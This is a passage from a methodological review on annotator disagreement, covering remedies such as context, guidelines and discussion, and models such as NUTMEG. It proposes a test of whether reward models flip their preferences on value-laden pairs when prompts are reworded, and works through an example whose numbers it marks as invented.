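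Chen and Zhang then tried a different remedy for each problem. For ambiguity, they added context, such as sentences that show how a word is used. For disagreement, they had annotators discuss an item online and write a guideline to prevent similar disputes. They tested both remedies on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity. Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% on the most ambiguous tenth of the word pairs and by 25.7% on the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% on the most disputed tenth of the word pairs and by 11.2% on the most disputed tenth of the comments.

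The sizes of these effects are uncertain because a tenth of 50 items is only five, and extreme scores tend to become less extreme on a second measurement. When Chen and Zhang added context to every item, disagreement rose slightly, by 2.1% for words and 3.5% for comments. If that rise is real, a likely reason is that people who understand an item better can become more confident in opposing views.

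Discussion can also help show which disagreements people can settle. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers discuss cases from an objective and a subjective classification task. Whether they resolved a case depended on how much they had disagreed and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it. A disagreement that survives a poor discussion may therefore still come from an error. Agreement can mislead too, because people sometimes give way to a more persistent colleague. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone to answer privately after the discussion and again some weeks later.

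Live discussion is slow and expensive, so *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the other annotators with a language model that questions each person Socratically. This makes scheduling easier but is risky on value-laden prompts. If the language model is biased towards one side, it could move many annotators in that direction, and the result would look like a resolved disagreement.

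### Careless annotators and real subgroups

Most existing datasets have no explanations, ranges or discussions. If they record who the annotators are, researchers can use a statistical model to look for disagreement between groups of annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) adapts an earlier method, MACE, which assumes that each item has one true label and estimates how often each annotator gives it. NUTMEG instead assumes that each item has one true label per group. An annotator gives the group's label with a probability that represents competence, and otherwise answers according to a personal habit, such as usually clicking "no". The method estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' competence together.

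Suppose 20 of 100 annotators are over 60 and consistently find a certain kind of joke rude, while the others don't. MACE would tend to score the older annotators as unreliable, whereas NUTMEG can detect that they agree with each other.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 500 items and five labels per item. A fifth of the annotators belonged to a minority group. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, the simulated annotators behaved according to NUTMEG's own assumptions, and its estimates of disagreement were still biased. They were too high when the two groups almost always agreed and too low when the groups almost always disagreed.

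Recovering a small group's view takes many labels per item. In a second simulation, in which the groups differed on 20% of items, five labels per item were enough to recover the view of a 30% minority 92% of the time, but even 15 were not enough for a 10% minority. The 92% should be compared with 80%, the accuracy of assuming that the minority always agrees with the majority. Part of the difficulty with small groups is that a random panel of five includes nobody from a 10% minority 59% of the time.

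On real ratings, labels from NUTMEG helped a classifier predict how different groups judge politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about offensiveness in ways unrelated to group membership. For example, some objected to an encouraging remark because it contained a swear word.

NUTMEG's main weakness on value-laden prompts is that it assumes everyone in a group would give the same label if they paid attention, so it counts a sincere dissenter within a group as careless. Repeat ratings would help to distinguish sincere dissenters from careless raters.

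### One test for value-laden pairs

The simplest way to combine evidence about labels and models is to report results separately for items that annotators agree on and items they dispute. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* does this for hate speech. Accuracy was about 80% on agreed posts and 58% on disputed ones, whether the model was trained on majority labels or on the full split of annotators' votes. Disagreement among annotators could explain the lower accuracy on disputed posts, so errors on agreed posts are better evidence of a model flaw.

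A fuller test for reward models would have five steps:

1. Choose value-laden pairs by topic, before looking at any labels. Match them with factual pairs that have checkable answers and similar differences in length.
2. Have ten people label each pair. They can choose A, B, "either is acceptable" or "no view", and they give a short reason.
3. Ask the same people again at least a month later, with the order of the responses swapped.
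4. Paraphrase the prompts but leave the responses unchanged. Two people who haven't seen any scores reject paraphrases that change the question, and ten new annotators label each pair under the new wording.
5. Train reward models from at least two base models on the same preference data, kept separate from the test pairs. Use identical settings and at least two random starting points for each base model, then record every margin before and after rewording.

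Choosing pairs by topic avoids the circular reasoning that *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* warns about, which is using disagreement as the evidence that a question is subjective. Researchers may still need help finding enough divisive pairs. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports that models trained directly to detect subjectivity were best at flagging value-laden arguments that people interpret differently. Researchers could use such a model to find candidates, but they should use the human labels to decide which pairs count as contested.

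With ten annotators per pair, researchers could separate agreed pairs from contested ones reasonably cleanly. They could call a pair agreed if at least nine annotators choose the same response, contested if the split is 7–3 or closer, and set 8–2 splits aside. If people in general are evenly divided, a panel of ten would meet the threshold for agreement only about 2% of the time, while a panel of five would be unanimous 6% of the time. A pair is unstable, whatever the split, if fewer than eight of the ten annotators repeat their first answer when asked again. If people answered at random, at least eight would repeat their first answer about 5% of the time.

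Researchers should run a small pilot before the main study, as Kraus and Kroll recommend, so they can fix design mistakes and ambiguous instructions.

Step 4 uses new annotators because people often disagree about whether a paraphrase changed the meaning. If the new panel splits much as the original did, it is hard to attribute a flip to the wording. Ten people can reveal only a large shift on any one pair, so smaller shifts have to be measured across many pairs.

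The random starting points provide a similar check on the base model. If two copies built on Llama from different starting points differ as much as a Llama copy and a Gemma copy, the base model isn't the cause. Generative reward models need a further check, because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that language models used as judges are inconsistent across repeated runs. Researchers should run each judge several times on the original wording and count a flip only when rewording changes its usual verdict.

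Testing 200 value-laden pairs, with two rounds of labels and one paraphrase per pair, would require 6,000 labels, or about 200 hours of work at two minutes per label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators spent about 164 hours on their two rounds.

The results would point to different explanations:

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation | Check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on agreed pairs | Model flaw | Did the new annotators also change their preference? |
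| Small-margin flips on stably contested pairs | Label disagreement, together with ordinary sensitivity to wording | Do factual pairs with similar margins flip as often? |
| Large-margin flips on stably contested pairs | Model flaw, since the model is both overconfident and sensitive to wording | Did training on majority labels inflate the margins? |
| Small-margin flips on pairs with unstable annotators | No settled preference | Did many annotators choose "no view"? |
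| Flips that follow a shift among the new annotators | Altered meaning, or preferences that depend on wording | Do the annotators' reasons mention something new in the prompt? |
| Flips with only one base model | Model flaw inherited from that base model | Does it recur from other random starting points? |
| Equal flip rates on factual and value-laden pairs with similar margins | General sensitivity to wording | Are the paraphrases equally extensive? |

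### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 200 value-laden pairs remain after researchers set aside the 8–2 splits and the pairs on which many annotators accept either response. Each has one checked paraphrase. On the matched factual pairs, the change in margin from rewording has a standard deviation of 0.5.

The earlier formula then gives the expected number of flips for each row. If small margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 20% of those pairs should flip. If large margins are spread evenly between 1 and 3, only about 0.2% should.

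| Annotators | Margin | Pairs | Flips | Expected flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Below 1 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed | 1 or more | 70 | 3 | Under 1 |
| Stably contested | Below 1 | 40 | 9 | 8 |
| Stably contested | 1 or more | 30 | 7 | Under 1 |
| Unstable | Below 1 | 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Unstable | 1 or more | 15 | 1 | Under 1 |
| All | | 200 | 30 | 17 |

The model flips on 23% of contested pairs (16 of 70) and 8% of agreed pairs (7 of 90), but among pairs with small margins the rates are almost the same, at 22.5% and 20%. Contested pairs flip more often overall partly because more of them have small margins, as expected when labelers disagree.

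The rest of the difference comes from pairs with large margins. The model flips on 7 of the 30 contested pairs and 3 of the 70 agreed pairs, a gap that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Because those seven contested pairs had large margins, something in the new wording must have moved their scores much further than it did on factual pairs.

According to the pattern table, label disagreement is the most likely explanation for nine of the 30 flips, which have small margins and are on contested pairs. Another six flips have small margins and are on unstable pairs. A model flaw is the most likely explanation for the remaining 15, seven on agreed pairs and eight with large margins on other pairs. These counts don't measure how much each cause contributed.

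The second base model helps explain the seven large-margin flips on contested pairs. If it was trained on the same labels and flips on only one of the seven, the labels alone can't account for the other six, and the researchers should look for a feature of the wording that affects the first base model. If it flips on all seven, the paraphrases may have changed the questions in a way that went undetected because there were too few new annotators, or both models may have learned the same misleading pattern from the training labels.

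### What a regression would add

The cut-offs in the example discard information, since a margin of 0.99 counts as small and a margin of 1.01 as large. A logistic regression can use the exact margins and splits, and can include the factual pairs too:

log odds of a flip = b₀ + b₁ × disagreement + b₂ × margin + b₃ × topic + b₄ × disagreement × margin

Topic is 1 for a value-laden pair and 0 for a factual one. If b₃ is clearly above zero, value-laden pairs flip more often than factual pairs with the same margin and disagreement. Estimating b₃ requires some value-laden pairs on which people agree and some factual pairs on which they don't, such as two correct answers of very different lengths. Otherwise topic and disagreement will be too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects.

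The last term in the regression allows the effect of disagreement to vary with the margin. In the invented example, the odds of a flip are 3.5 times as high on contested pairs as on agreed ones if researchers ignore margins. The ratio is 1.2 among small-margin pairs and 6.8 among large-margin pairs. Without the last term, the regression would give a single ratio of about 2.6, which is too high for small-margin pairs and too low for large-margin ones.

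Researchers should fit the regression with and without the margin, because controlling for the margin removes any effect that divided labels have on flips by shrinking margins. With the margin included, a coefficient near zero for disagreement would mean only that disagreement doesn't cause flips in some other way. Divided labels could still cause flips by shrinking margins.

Thirty flips are too few for this many terms, since a common rule of thumb is about ten flips per term. Using five paraphrases of each pair would produce more flips, but those from the same pair tend to occur together, so the analysis has to group them. The measurements are also imprecise. Ten labels give only a rough estimate of how people divide, and a single original wording gives only a rough estimate of the model's usual margin. If the margin estimate is noisy, an effect of the margin can appear in the regression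 as an effect of disagreement.

Even with thousands of pairs, some conclusions would remain uncertain. Stable disagreement may still come from annotators reading an instruction differently, and their written reasons won't always reveal this, because people don't always know why they prefer something. The results would also apply only to the population the annotators came from.

A flip that occurs with both base models could come from the labels or from a weakness the models share, since Llama and Gemma learned from overlapping kinds of text. Adding more base models would help only to the extent that their developers trained them differently.

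The regression can't establish that disagreement causes flips, because divisive pairs differ from other pairs in many ways. They may be longer, more delicately worded or less common in the training data. To test the cause, researchers could keep the texts the same and change the labels. They would train one copy of a model on labels that split 90 to 10 on a set of pairs and another on labels that split 55 to 45, then compare how often each flips on those pairs. The labels would be partly artificial, so the experiment would measure how divided labels affect a model, but not how much of the fragility in existing reward models they cause.
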